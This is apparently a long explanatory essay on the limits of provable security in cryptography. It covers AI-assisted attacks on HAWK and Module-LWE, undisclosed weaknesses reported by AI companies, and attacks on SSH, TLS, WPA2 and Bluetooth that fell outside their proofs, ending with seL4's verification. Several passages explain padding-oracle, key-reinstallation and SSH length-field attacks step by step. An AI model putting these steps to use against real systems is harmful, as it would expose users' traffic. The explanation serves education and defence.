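Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work on HAWK took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. A researcher who wasn't a lattice specialist gave occasional advice on organising the project. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one dropped the decisive idea as infeasible before another made it work. Human experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding that idea.

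Anthropic published the attack on July 28, 2026. Its code recovers a working key for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a target, in an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The attack is still impractical against the full-size versions, but it reduces the estimated number of operations from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to at most 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. The specification's rules of thumb give lower figures of about 2⁸¹ and 2¹⁴⁷. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the HAWK team confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on July 29. Doubling the parameters would have restored the security but made HAWK uncompetitive.

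The reduction still turns any forger's program into one that solves omSVP. The attack weakened the other assumption, since recovering a matching basis from the public key now takes far less work than the designers had estimated. The assumption that smLIP has no polynomial-time solution still stands, because the new attack takes exponential time. But users need each key to withstand a specific amount of work, and HAWK's keys no longer met that requirement.

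The attack could also have come from elsewhere. An anonymous preprint dated July 17 reached a weaker attack by a different route, and Hengyi Luo later attributed it to GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model. Once van Gent and Pulles had published their result, an attacker needed only one new idea to attack HAWK.

### The algorithm for module lattices

Nobody had deployed HAWK, but two other lattice schemes are NIST standards. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces signatures. Most web browsers and servers already support ML-KEM.

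ML-KEM's security depends on a problem called learning with errors, or LWE. Suppose a secret consists of two numbers, x and y, and that only remainders after division by 17 count. The public key is a list of equations that are slightly wrong:

3x + 5y ≈ 7  
7x + 2y ≈ 11  
11x + 6y ≈ 13

Each equation is off by at most 1. If the equations were exact, the elimination method taught in school would solve them. With errors, elimination adds the errors together until they hide the answer. The secret is x = 4, y = 9, and given a few more equations, an attacker could find it by trying all 289 pairs. The smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns, too many to search this way.

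In plain LWE the coefficients are independent. ML-KEM uses Module-LWE, which arranges them in blocks of 256 by 256 and derives each block from a single row by shifting it along and flipping some signs. A public key therefore takes only 800 bytes in the smallest version of ML-KEM, compared with 9,616 in the smallest version of FrodoKEM, a comparable scheme without this structure. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the best practical attacks ignored the structure, so cryptographers assumed that it didn't help an attacker.

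On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that exploits the structure. Its running time is about n^(poly(k) · log n), where n is the size of a block and k is the number of blocks in a row. For fixed k this is quasi-polynomial, growing faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. Several members had seen drafts since November 16. The assessment estimates that the attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations and are already far from feasible.

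An algorithm can be a major advance and still lose to the old one at every size in use. The following figures are invented, but have roughly the right shape. They compare an old attack that takes 2ⁿᐟ² steps with a new one whose exponent is 20 times the square of log₂ n:

| Block size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
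| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2³⁹²⁰ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁵¹²⁰ |

The new attack does better only in the last two rows, and ML-KEM never uses parameters in that range. Its stronger versions keep n at 256 and raise k from 2 to 3 or 4, and the work the new attack requires rises steeply with k.

The algorithm doesn't affect the theorems about ML-KEM or, formally, the premise that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm solves Module-LWE. It also doesn't change the advantage a user should assume at n = 256, because the older attacks still require the least computation there. But it did refute the belief that structured lattices become exponentially harder for a quantum computer as the blocks grow. That belief was much of the reason for trusting them. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but whether they can improve it enough to matter at n = 256 is unknown.

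Before the paper came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a gloomier view. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that Module-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and recalled asking the standard's supporters in 2022 "why dance on the ledge?" when they could have accepted larger keys. After seeing the paper, he added that the algorithm's running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank k, so the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve that part (quoted in Tsai 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). His complaint still seems fair, because the designers accepted extra structure to save a few kilobytes and the new algorithm relies on that structure.

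By contrast, CIRG judges that Anthropic's three companion papers strengthen the theoretical case for encryption based on plain LWE, which uses unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on mainstream schemes using either structured or unstructured lattices. Failing to find an attack is usually weak evidence of security, but it is stronger evidence here because Anthropic had just succeeded on a closely related problem.

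Researchers have also claimed to break plain LWE. In *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, Chen (2024) announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for it, then withdrew the claim within days. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose work had led to Shor's algorithm, announced another. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry had proved by August 15 that his algorithm couldn't work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

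### The weaknesses that the companies have not described

On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had told the government of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but said these posed no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. In its guidance, the NSA lists several methods that operators should find and remove, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. None of these methods is approved for such networks, and the NSA doesn't say in the guidance that anyone has broken or weakened them. As a stopgap, it allows larger versions of older algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

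Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The statement places the weaknesses in "the underlying mathematics" of some of the cryptography that protects the internet, so they aren't ordinary programming errors. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule.

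The companies haven't named the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also haven't said how much work an attack would take, which key sizes would be vulnerable, or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. The weak algorithms are probably among the older public-key methods that post-quantum cryptography replaces, since that is the recommended remedy, but neither announcement confirms this.

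Any reductions behind these schemes remain true, whichever schemes they are. But outsiders can no longer tell how much security the reductions guarantee, because they don't know what advantage to assume an attacker has against the underlying problem. In Rogaway's terms, users of these schemes were relying on everyone's ignorance, and some people now know more than the rest. The two companies found the weaknesses separately, so a third group may well find them too.

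Some organisations have acted without knowing the details. On December 3, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web, moved its deadline for full post-quantum protection from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI (Cloudflare, 2026).

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to set each of N variables to true or false so that a list of conditions is met, with at most three variables in each condition. The hypothesis was that the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially, at least as fast as 2ᶜᴺ for some fixed c above zero. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly than that for every such c.

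This result matters much less to encryption than it may seem. The hypothesis concerned the worst case, so it never implied that a randomly chosen key would be safe, and the reductions behind deployed ciphers assume that other problems are hard. The new algorithm also doesn't run in polynomial time, so it leaves open both P versus NP and the usual assumption that no polynomial-time attack exists.

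An attacker can rewrite the search for a key as a 3-SAT puzzle. To find an AES key from a known message and its ciphertext, she needs a variable for nearly every intermediate bit of the encryption, perhaps 30,000 in all. If solving a puzzle with N variables took 2 to the power N/log₂ N steps, this one would take about 2²⁰¹⁷, far more than the 2¹²⁸ needed to try every key. The rewriting helps only if the key is very long and the puzzle has not many more variables than the key has bits.

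Structured lattices come closer to this, probably because their compact description keeps the puzzle small. CIRG mentions recent attacks on them that use OpenAI's result, run on ordinary computers, and take slightly less than exponential time. It treats these attacks as separate from Anthropic's quantum algorithm and still recommends moving to the current standards.

The refutation was much worse for theorems that assumed the hypothesis. Complexity theorists had proved many results of the form "if the hypothesis holds, this problem takes exponential time". These results are all still true, but because the hypothesis is false, they give no information about how long these problems take.

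### Worst-case guarantees

Merkle and Hellman's scheme failed because its keys came from an easy subset of a hard problem's instances. Some problems have no such subset. In Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme, an eavesdropper has to tell remainders of squares, after division by a fixed modulus, from other numbers. Suppose a program can do this for most numbers but fails on a particular number x. The cryptanalyst can multiply x by the square of a random number and take the remainder. The result is random, but it is the remainder of a square exactly when x is. He can therefore run the program on several of these results and take the majority answer. So for a given modulus, if any numbers are hard to classify, a random one is hard too.

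Regev proved, in the form Chen uses, that anyone who can solve random instances of LWE can also use a quantum computer to find approximately short vectors in every lattice of the corresponding dimension. Random LWE keys are therefore hard to break if finding such vectors is hard in even a few of those lattices. HAWK's keys had no comparable guarantee, because its designers had simplified key generation and so departed from the earlier theory.

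A worst-case reduction supports a hardness assumption but does not prove it. Regev's reduction is also so loose that it gives no useful bound at practical key sizes. For Module-LWE, the equivalent theorems cover only lattices that share its structure, which are the ones Anthropic's algorithm attacks.

### Hybrids and replaceable algorithms

A system can also use two schemes at once, so that it stays secure if either scheme's hardness assumption holds. Web browsers commonly combine ML-KEM with the elliptic-curve method X25519.

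Suppose the first scheme gives both parties a shared key K₁, the second gives them K₂, and they use the XOR of the two. Let the attacker's advantage measure how well she can tell the resulting key from random bits. A cryptanalyst who wants to attack the first scheme receives a string that is either K₁ or random. He runs the second scheme himself, so he knows K₂. He combines K₂ with his string and gives the result to the attacker's program, along with everything an eavesdropper would have seen. If his string was K₁, the program sees a real hybrid key, and otherwise it sees random bits. He therefore does exactly as well against the first scheme as the program does against the hybrid. He can swap the two schemes and repeat the argument, which gives

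Adv(hybrid) ≤ min(Adv(first), Adv(second)).

If somebody breaks X25519 completely, its advantage becomes 1 and the hybrid is still as strong as ML-KEM.

This proof covers only eavesdroppers. An attacker who can submit ciphertexts and learn the resulting keys defeats the XOR with three queries. To find the key for the ciphertext pair (c₁, c₂), she makes two ciphertexts of her own, d₁ and d₂, and asks for the keys of (c₁, d₂), (d₁, c₂) and (d₁, d₂). None of these is the pair she is attacking, but XORing the three answers cancels everything except the key she wants. Designers prevent this by hashing both keys together with the ciphertexts, which adds a term for the hash function to the bound.

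A hybrid also gives little protection if the same line of attack breaks both of its schemes, so CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. A large quantum computer would break X25519, leaving the hybrid only as secure as ML-KEM.

CIRG also advises engineers to build systems in which they can quickly replace one algorithm with another. NIST has already chosen a backup for ML-KEM called HQC. Otto (2026) notes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that HQC uses different mathematics. Replacement works only if engineers also remove the old algorithm. Sweet32 was possible in 2016 because many servers still accepted 3DES long after better ciphers were available.

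Users can replace a signature scheme fairly late, because a forger gains nothing once everyone has stopped accepting the old one. Encryption needs to be replaced sooner. The NSA warns that adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic to decrypt later, and a new algorithm does not protect messages they have already stored.

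## Attacks that cryptographic proofs left out of their models

An attacker can also break a system with a security proof by doing something the proof's model leaves out, without making any progress on the underlying hard problem. This happened to SSH, TLS and WPA2, which protect remote logins, web traffic and Wi-Fi. The attacks did not break the ciphers, and nobody found a mistake in the proofs.

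### SSH

Administrators use SSH to log in to remote computers. SSH sends data in packets, and the first four bytes of each packet give its length. In the 2000s the sender usually encrypted the whole packet in CBC mode, including the length, and attached a MAC tag so that the receiver could detect changes.

In 2002 Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre showed that an attacker could win the guessing game against the standard version of this design. They proved that several slightly modified versions were secure even if the attacker could submit her own ciphertexts. One kept CBC but started each packet from a fresh random block, and another used counter mode.

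In their model, the receiver takes a complete ciphertext and returns either a message or a single error symbol. A real SSH receiver can't work like that, because it doesn't know where the packet ends. It has to decrypt the first block to find the length, wait until that much data has arrived, and only then check the tag.

In 2009 Albrecht, Paterson and Watson used this wait in an attack, described in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*. The attacker records a ciphertext block she wants to read and sends it to the server as the start of a new packet. The server decrypts it and treats the first 32 bits of the result as a length. She then sends random data, one block at a time. Once the server has received enough data to check the tag, it finds the tag wrong and closes the connection. The amount of data she had to send gives her the length, and therefore those 32 bits.

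They aren't yet the bits she wants. A CBC receiver runs each block backwards through the cipher and XORs the result with the preceding ciphertext block. The target block now follows a different block than it did originally, but the cipher's part of the result is the same in both places and cancels out:

original text = text read as a length ⊕ old preceding block ⊕ new preceding block

The attacker can see both preceding blocks on the network. If the length begins 0101 and the two blocks begin 1100 and 0110, the original text begins 1111.

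OpenSSH, then the dominant implementation, made this harder by rejecting any length above 2¹⁸. A random length passes only if its first 14 bits are all zero, which happens about once in 16,384 attempts. When it does, the attacker learns 14 bits of the text. To get all 32 bits, she also needs the length to fit a whole number of cipher blocks, which lowers her chance to 2⁻¹⁸, or about one in 262,000. Albrecht and colleagues recovered 14 bits several times from an unmodified server. They never saw the 32-bit attack succeed there in the time they had, and tested it on a server they had altered to accept more lengths. Removing OpenSSH's length checks would have made the attack work every time.

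A failed attempt closes the connection, but some programs reconnect automatically and send the same password in the same position. An attacker who chooses when to make each attempt could then recover 32 bits of the password in at most 16,400 connections.

The CBC version with the security proof would have been at least as vulnerable. If OpenSSH had added it in the obvious way, the attacker could have chosen the preceding block instead of waiting for a suitable one, and could have won the guessing game every time, for an advantage of 1. The counter-mode version resists these attacks. Both versions had a security proof in 2002, so a designer couldn't have used the proofs to tell which was safe.

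OpenSSH changed its settings to prefer counter mode, and *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (Paterson and Watson, 2010) gave a new security proof for it. Their model lets the attacker deliver a ciphertext in pieces. Boldyreva and colleagues generalized the model in 2012.

OpenSSH also patched its CBC mode so that counting bytes no longer worked. In *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (2016), Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues bypassed the patch by measuring how long the server took to compute the tag. They scanned the internet and found about 20,000 OpenSSH servers vulnerable to the new attack and another 131,000 still vulnerable to the 2009 attack. They also corrected and extended the 2012 model and used it to prove three newer SSH modes secure as OpenSSH implements them.

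### TLS

TLS encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. In its early versions, the sender attached a MAC tag to each message and then encrypted both, often in CBC mode. Krawczyk proved in 2001 that this method was secure, and assured users that the implementations of the day were safe. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, point out that he left out padding and assumed that every packet starts from a fresh random block. Attackers later exploited both simplifications.

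CBC needs whole blocks, so a TLS sender fills the last one with padding. Each padding byte has a value one less than the number of padding bytes, so three bytes of padding are 2, 2, 2. The receiver decrypts the message, checks the padding, removes it and checks the tag. If either check fails, it rejects the message.

In 2003 Canvel and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover plaintext if she can tell whether the padding check or the tag check failed, for instance from the time it takes. To find the last byte, p, of an encrypted block, she XORs a guess g into the last byte of the block before it and sends the server a message ending in these two blocks. CBC decryption then gives the server p ⊕ g as the last byte. If her guess is right, this is 0, which is valid padding, and the server goes on to check the tag. Nearly every wrong guess fails the padding check. She therefore needs at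 most about 256 guesses for the byte, however long the key is, and can then work backwards through the block. Each wrong guess ends the connection, so the attack works only on secrets that the victim sends repeatedly, such as a password.

TLS 1.1, published in 2006, included a countermeasure to this. If the padding was wrong, the receiver now processed the message as if it had none and rejected it when the tag check failed. The receiver still had slightly more data to process than it would with valid padding, but the difference seemed too small to exploit.

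In 2011, Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton published a proof for this version that included padding in the model. They assumed that the receiver doesn't reveal why it rejects a message, and warned that their results might not apply if it does. Two years later, AlFardan and Paterson measured the small timing difference and used it to recover plaintext, an attack they called Lucky Thirteen. The attack didn't contradict the proof, because the timing difference violated that assumption.

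Krawczyk also assumed that each packet starts from an unpredictable block. TLS 1.0 instead used the last ciphertext block of the previous packet, which an attacker can see in advance, and the BEAST attack exploited this in 2011. TLS 1.3 (2018) dropped CBC and requires all implementations to support Galois Counter Mode (GCM), which combines counter mode with an authentication tag. Counter mode doesn't need padding, because the sender can cut the keystream to the length of the message.

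### WPA2

In WPA2, which has protected most Wi-Fi networks since the mid-2000s, a device and an access point first agree on a key by exchanging four messages, known as the handshake. They then encrypt traffic with that key.

Both the handshake and the encryption had security proofs, which the cryptographer Matthew Green describes in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017). A 2005 proof by He, Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with or replays messages. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure, provided that the sender never uses the same nonce twice with one key. A nonce is a number meant to be used only once, like the counter in counter mode.

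When the device receives the third handshake message, it installs the key, sets the nonce to 0, and then sends the fourth message as confirmation. Wireless messages often get lost, so an access point that receives no confirmation sends the third message again. The device then reinstalls the key and resets the nonce to 0.

*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) describes an attack on the WPA2 handshake. The attacker sits between the device and the access point and blocks the device's confirmation of the third handshake message, so the access point sends that message again. By then the device has encrypted some packets. When it receives the repeated message, it reinstalls the key and starts encrypting new packets with pads it has already used. If the attacker knows or can guess one of two packets encrypted with the same pad, she can read the other. With GCMP, one of WPA2's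 encryption methods, she can also forge packets in both directions.

The attack, KRACK for short, is consistent with the 2005 theorem because it doesn't reveal the key. It is also consistent with the encryption theorem, which covers only nonces that never repeat. Nobody had proved that WPA2 meets this condition, which depends on how the two stages interact.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) examines why the 2005 analysis by He et al. missed KRACK. The 2005 model left out the encryption that uses the key and the counter that KRACK resets, and it treated the handshake as a single run with no repeated messages. Any one of these simplifications was enough to hide the attack.

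The first repairs were a countermeasure that Vanhoef and Piessens suggested and a slightly different one that the IEEE, which publishes the standard, adopted. In 2018 the same two researchers bypassed both.

Cremers and colleagues then built a much more detailed model, with repeated messages, the sleep mode that devices use to save power, and an attacker who learns the key as soon as any nonce repeats. This last assumption is cautious, since a real attacker often gains less from a repeat. They used a program called Tamarin to prove about 70 lemmas, which show that keys stay secret as long as a device never resets the nonce of a key it is already using. They couldn't determine whether an attacker can still make a device reinstall the key for broadcast messages, which might allow old broadcasts to be replayed. Their proof also doesn't cover faulty products, such as some Wi-Fi chips that kept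 transmitting data after the device had disconnected, a flaw called Kr00k.

### The random oracle

Cryptographers seem to have left out most of these details because they didn't expect them to matter, but they often simplify hash functions deliberately. In the random oracle model, which Bellare and Rogaway introduced, everyone gets hash values from an imaginary box. The box returns a random output for each new input, and the same output whenever that input is repeated. This makes many proofs much easier, because the cryptanalyst in a reduction can take the place of the box, see every input that the attacker's program tries, and choose the outputs.

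No such box exists. A real hash function such as SHA-256 is a short public program that an attacker can study or build into a program of her own. Koblitz and Menezes relay Bernstein's suggestion to read the model as assuming that the attack won't exploit any feature of the hash function. The arbitrary adversary principle is supposed to rule out such restrictions on the attacker's strategy. A proof in this model covers attacks on the rest of the scheme, however ingenious, but not attacks that exploit features of the hash function.

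In 1998 Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. A simplified version adds a step to a secure signature scheme. Before signing a message, the signer runs the message as a program, with the message's own text as input, and publishes the secret key if the output equals the message's hash.

With a random oracle, this is harmless. The program's output doesn't depend on the box's random choice, so with 256-bit hashes the two match with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. With SHA-256, the attacker asks for a signature on the text of a program that computes SHA-256. Run on its own text, this program outputs exactly the message's hash, and the signer gives away the key. The same trick works for any other hash function, because each of them has a program. (The full construction needs more machinery, so that the signer can check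 the output quickly whatever the hash function.)

So nobody can prove in general that schemes secure in the random oracle model are also secure in the real world. But no sensible engineer would add that instruction, so the example doesn't threaten ordinary signatures. Koblitz and Menezes argue that all the failures found in more than two decades were similarly contrived, and that random oracles are relatively harmless.

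A 2025 result makes this position harder to defend. It concerns systems in which a computer does a long calculation and gives others a short proof that the answer is right, so that they don't have to repeat the work. In the interactive version, the prover first commits to some claims about the calculation. The verifier then picks a random challenge, which a prover that has made false claims will almost certainly fail. To remove the interaction, designers use the Fiat–Shamir transformation, in which the prover computes the challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far. If the hash function were a random oracle, a dishonest prover could only keep changing its claims in the hope of getting a challenge it could pass.

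*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) attacks a standard system of this kind based on GKR, a well-known protocol for checking calculations written as circuits. For any hash function the system uses, the attack constructs a circuit and a false statement about that circuit, along with a proof of the statement that the system accepts. The idea resembles the one from 1998. The circuit contains the hash function, so it can compute the challenge as it runs and adjust its values to pass.

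They also showed that for any circuit and any output an attacker wants, there is a second circuit that computes the same function but has an accepted proof that it produces that output, even when it doesn't. Testing the second circuit on every possible input would reveal nothing wrong.

Nobody designed this protocol to fail, and people use it in practice. But the attacker has to supply the circuit, since the method doesn't produce false proofs about an ordinary circuit that somebody else chose. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, writes in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* that the situations are still highly contrived and that he doesn't expect practical attacks. Green is more worried, and warns in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) that ideal models can create confidence in schemes that are totally insecure. The risk probably depends on who writes the programs.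 Schneier's view is reasonable for a company that checks proofs about its own software, but less so for a service that accepts programs from strangers.

### The case against "provable security"

In the late 1990s the cryptographer Victor Shoup wrote that a reduction rules out "all possible shortcuts, even ones we have not yet even imagined". Koblitz and Menezes reply that this has repeatedly turned out to be false. They have been collecting failures since 2004 and sort them by which part of the argument was wrong.

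Some proofs describe a different protocol from the one in use. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other a point on an elliptic curve, with coordinates x and y. Each device combines the point it receives with its own secret number to get the shared key. Both then display a six-digit code, and the owner confirms that the codes match. The devices compute the code from only the x-coordinates and some random numbers, but in a proof Lindell published in 2009, they use both coordinates of each point.

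Nine years later, Biham and Neumann found an attack that uses the difference. The attacker intercepts both points and changes each y to 0. The codes still match, because they don't depend on y. But multiplying an altered point by an even number gives the curve's zero element, which many implementations turn into a key of 0. A quarter of the time, both secret numbers are even and the attacker knows the key. In Lindell's version, the codes would have differed in all but about one case in a million.

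Other proofs use a definition that allows something harmful. Since 1984, the standard definition of a secure signature has required that nobody can forge one, but not that a signature be valid under only one key. Suppose Alice signs her number in an online lottery and wins. With some schemes, Bob can create a new key under which Alice's signature is also valid, and claim the prize. In 2015 somebody noticed that a similar attack would work on a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. The attacker could have obtained a certificate for any website. The designers fixed the protocol before anyone used it.

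Koblitz and Menezes also count loose reductions among the failures. The signature scheme MQDSS, for example, had a claimed security of 128 bits, but a 2019 attack needed only 2⁹⁵ operations. The attack didn't contradict the scheme's reduction. Other proofs are wrong, including those for OAEP, a padding method for RSA encryption, and OCB2, an encryption mode that became an international standard.

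Changing a signature scheme to make its security easier to prove can open it to attacks that the proof doesn't cover. Gennaro, Halevi and Rabin devised a version of RSA signatures whose proof doesn't need a random oracle. The public key is a pair of numbers, n and t, and a signature s on a message with hash h is valid if sʰ leaves remainder t after division by n. Bob can therefore take Alice's signature, choose any n, and calculate the t that makes the signature valid under his own key. For example, if s = 5 and h = 3, then sʰ is 125. Bob chooses n = 77, finds a remainder of 48, and publishes (77, 48) as his key. Ordinary RSA signatures with a fixed exponent don't have this weakness, though their proof does use a random oracle.

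Koblitz and Menezes write that proofs are still useful because they impose discipline on designers and rule out whole categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest. They object mainly to how cryptographers present proofs, and would like the field to drop the phrase "proof of security" and speak of arguments instead.

### Goldreich's reply

Goldreich's *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) responded sharply to their first article. He argues that when a proved scheme fails because its definition was inadequate, people should blame the definition, not the proof. In his view, designers can't rely on intuition instead, because the adversary's intuition is the one that matters. He adds that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often than those with clear definitions and rigorous analysis.

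This last claim is important and probably true, but he gives no figures for it, and neither do Koblitz and Menezes. A list of broken schemes that had proofs can't show whether proofs help unless somebody also counts the broken schemes that had none.

The two sides disagree less about definitions than their tone suggests. The Bluetooth, SSH and TLS cases all fit Goldreich's description, since each theorem was about something other than the real system. But the same defence can be made after every such failure. A company choosing a protocol needs to know beforehand whether the definition is adequate, and it can't learn that from a correct proof.

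They disagree more sharply about random oracles. Goldreich accepts the random oracle model as a sanity check but wants to abolish it as a standard of security. He also thinks contrived counterexamples deserve attention, because what looks contrived in one setting may be natural in another. He notes that people once thought it far-fetched to worry about attackers who can submit any ciphertext they like, but such attacks later harmed real systems. The 2025 attack on GKR supports him, because it needed only a contrived circuit, whereas the 1998 counterexample needed a contrived scheme.

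### Whether the repairs converge

Stebila (2018), in *Provable security of Internet protocols*, lists a series of increasingly realistic definitions of authenticated encryption, which protects messages from reading and alteration. Six papers contributed to the series between 2000 and 2012 alone. This could mean that cryptographers are approaching a complete model, or that they add whatever the latest attacker used.

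*Cryptanalysis vs. Provable Security* (2012) compares the process to physics, where theories describe reality better and better but nobody can know that one of them is final. Cryptography is in a slightly worse position than physics, because good attackers read security proofs to look for effects the proofs neglect.

The better repairs block more than the latest attack. A proof that lets the attacker deliver a ciphertext in pieces covers every way of cutting it up, including the one that Albrecht, Paterson and Watson used. The 2020 model of WPA2 covers every way of making a nonce repeat through the mechanisms it includes, so it could rule out variants of KRACK that nobody had tried. By contrast, the first countermeasures against KRACK addressed particular attacks and lasted about a year.

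Even a general repair covers only the part of the system that somebody has modelled. In 2016 researchers proved ChaCha20-Poly1305 and other SSH encryption modes secure. In 2023 the Terrapin attack deleted packets from the start of connections that used ChaCha20-Poly1305. The attacker inserts an extra message before encryption begins, which puts the two sides' packet counters out of step. She can then remove the first encrypted packet without either side noticing. The proof covered the encrypted packets and assumed that the counters agreed at the start. As with KRACK, the gap in the proof was between the handshake and the encryption.

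New uses also create gaps in security definitions. The 1984 definition of signatures was reasonable when people expected to use digital signatures like handwritten ones, because nobody had a reason to claim another person's signature. Online lotteries and automatic certificates gave people a reason to do so.

These attacks required somebody to compare the model with the real protocol and notice a difference, but they didn't require unusual computing power. The standards and proofs were public throughout, yet noticing the difference took two years for TLS, seven for SSH, nine for Bluetooth and twelve for WPA2. These delays mainly reflect how few people were looking, so they are poor evidence of how long a more determined search would take to find a gap.

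Designers can also remove a troublesome feature instead of modelling it. Padding attacks on TLS continued through a decade of better models and patches. TLS 1.3 removed CBC padding, which ended the attacks for its own connections. Cremers and colleagues note that TLS 1.3 is relatively easy to analyse and has been studied extensively and in detail. By contrast, WPA2 is part of a standard more than 3,000 pages long, and its handshake went 15 years without a proof detailed enough to reveal KRACK.

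## What has been proved about the seL4 kernel

The proofs for SSH and WPA2 were about simplified descriptions of those protocols, and attackers exploited details that the descriptions left out. The proofs about the seL4 kernel instead cover its C code and, on some processors, the machine code that the compiler produces from it.

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with access to all the hardware. It keeps programs apart by controlling the page tables, which determine what memory each program can read and write. A music player can't read a banking app's memory because the kernel has left that memory out of the player's table. Nothing limits the kernel itself this way. An attacker who can make it write a single wrong page table entry may get access to the whole machine, however well the other programs are written.

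Mainstream operating systems consist of tens of millions of lines of code. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) applies the usual estimate of one to three bugs per thousand lines and infers that these systems contain thousands of faults. Heiser helped to create seL4, which is a microkernel, meaning that its designers moved everything they could out of the privileged mode. File systems, networking and nearly all device drivers run as ordinary programs, which leaves only 10,000 to 12,000 lines in the kernel. Its small size makes a proof feasible, because the effort of proof grows with the square of the specification's size.

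### Capabilities

A program on seL4 needs a capability for every operation it requests from the kernel. A capability is a token that identifies one object, such as a page of memory or a channel to another program, and lists the holder's rights to it. The kernel keeps all capabilities in its own memory and programs refer to them by number, so a program can't forge one. A program can pass on a copy with the same rights or fewer, and the owner can later revoke the copies.

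Most operating systems instead attach a list of permitted users to each file. This lets an attacker misuse a trusted program's permissions. Suppose a printing service has permission to write to the billing log and lets customers name a file for their receipts. If a customer names the billing log, the service overwrites it, because the system checks only whether the service has permission. With capabilities, the customer would have to give the service a capability for the file, and she doesn't have one for the log.

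The kernel also uses capabilities to manage memory. At startup it gives capabilities for all free memory to the first program, which shares them out. For the kernel to create something, such as a new thread, the program requesting it must supply the memory from its own share. The kernel therefore can't run out of memory, and a hostile program can't use up memory that belongs to others.

### Refinement

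*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the first proof, which connects three descriptions of the kernel in the proof assistant Isabelle. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines long, states what each system call does. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, in 13,000 lines that the team generated from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The third is the C code, 8,700 lines that programmers wrote by hand and a tool translated into Isabelle.

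The kernel's two specifications and its C code differ in how much detail they give about the scheduler, which decides what runs next. The abstract specification lets it pick any thread that is ready to run, or none. The executable specification requires it to search the queues, starting with the highest priority. The C code implements that search with arrays and pointers.

A lower description refines an upper one if the upper one allows everything the lower one can do:

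behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(executable specification) ⊆ behaviours(abstract specification)

The team proved the two inclusions separately, and together they give functional correctness. Nobody can list all the behaviours of a kernel, so each proof compares single steps. It uses a relation R(σ, s), which holds when the upper state σ and the lower state s describe the same situation. The proof has to show that the starting states match and that

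if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′).

For every step in the lower description, there is a step in the upper one that leaves the two matching again. By induction, this holds for runs of any length.

In a simplified version of the scheduler, suppose threads A, B and C are ready. The abstract state contains the set {A, B, C}. The C code has B in a high-priority queue and A and C in a lower one, and R holds if the queues contain exactly the threads in the set. The code picks B, which the abstract specification allows. But if the code for deleting a thread left the thread in its queue, R would no longer hold after a deletion, and the team couldn't finish the proof until somebody fixed the code.

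Most of the work went into proving invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every system call. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, and had to show that every kernel operation preserves each one.

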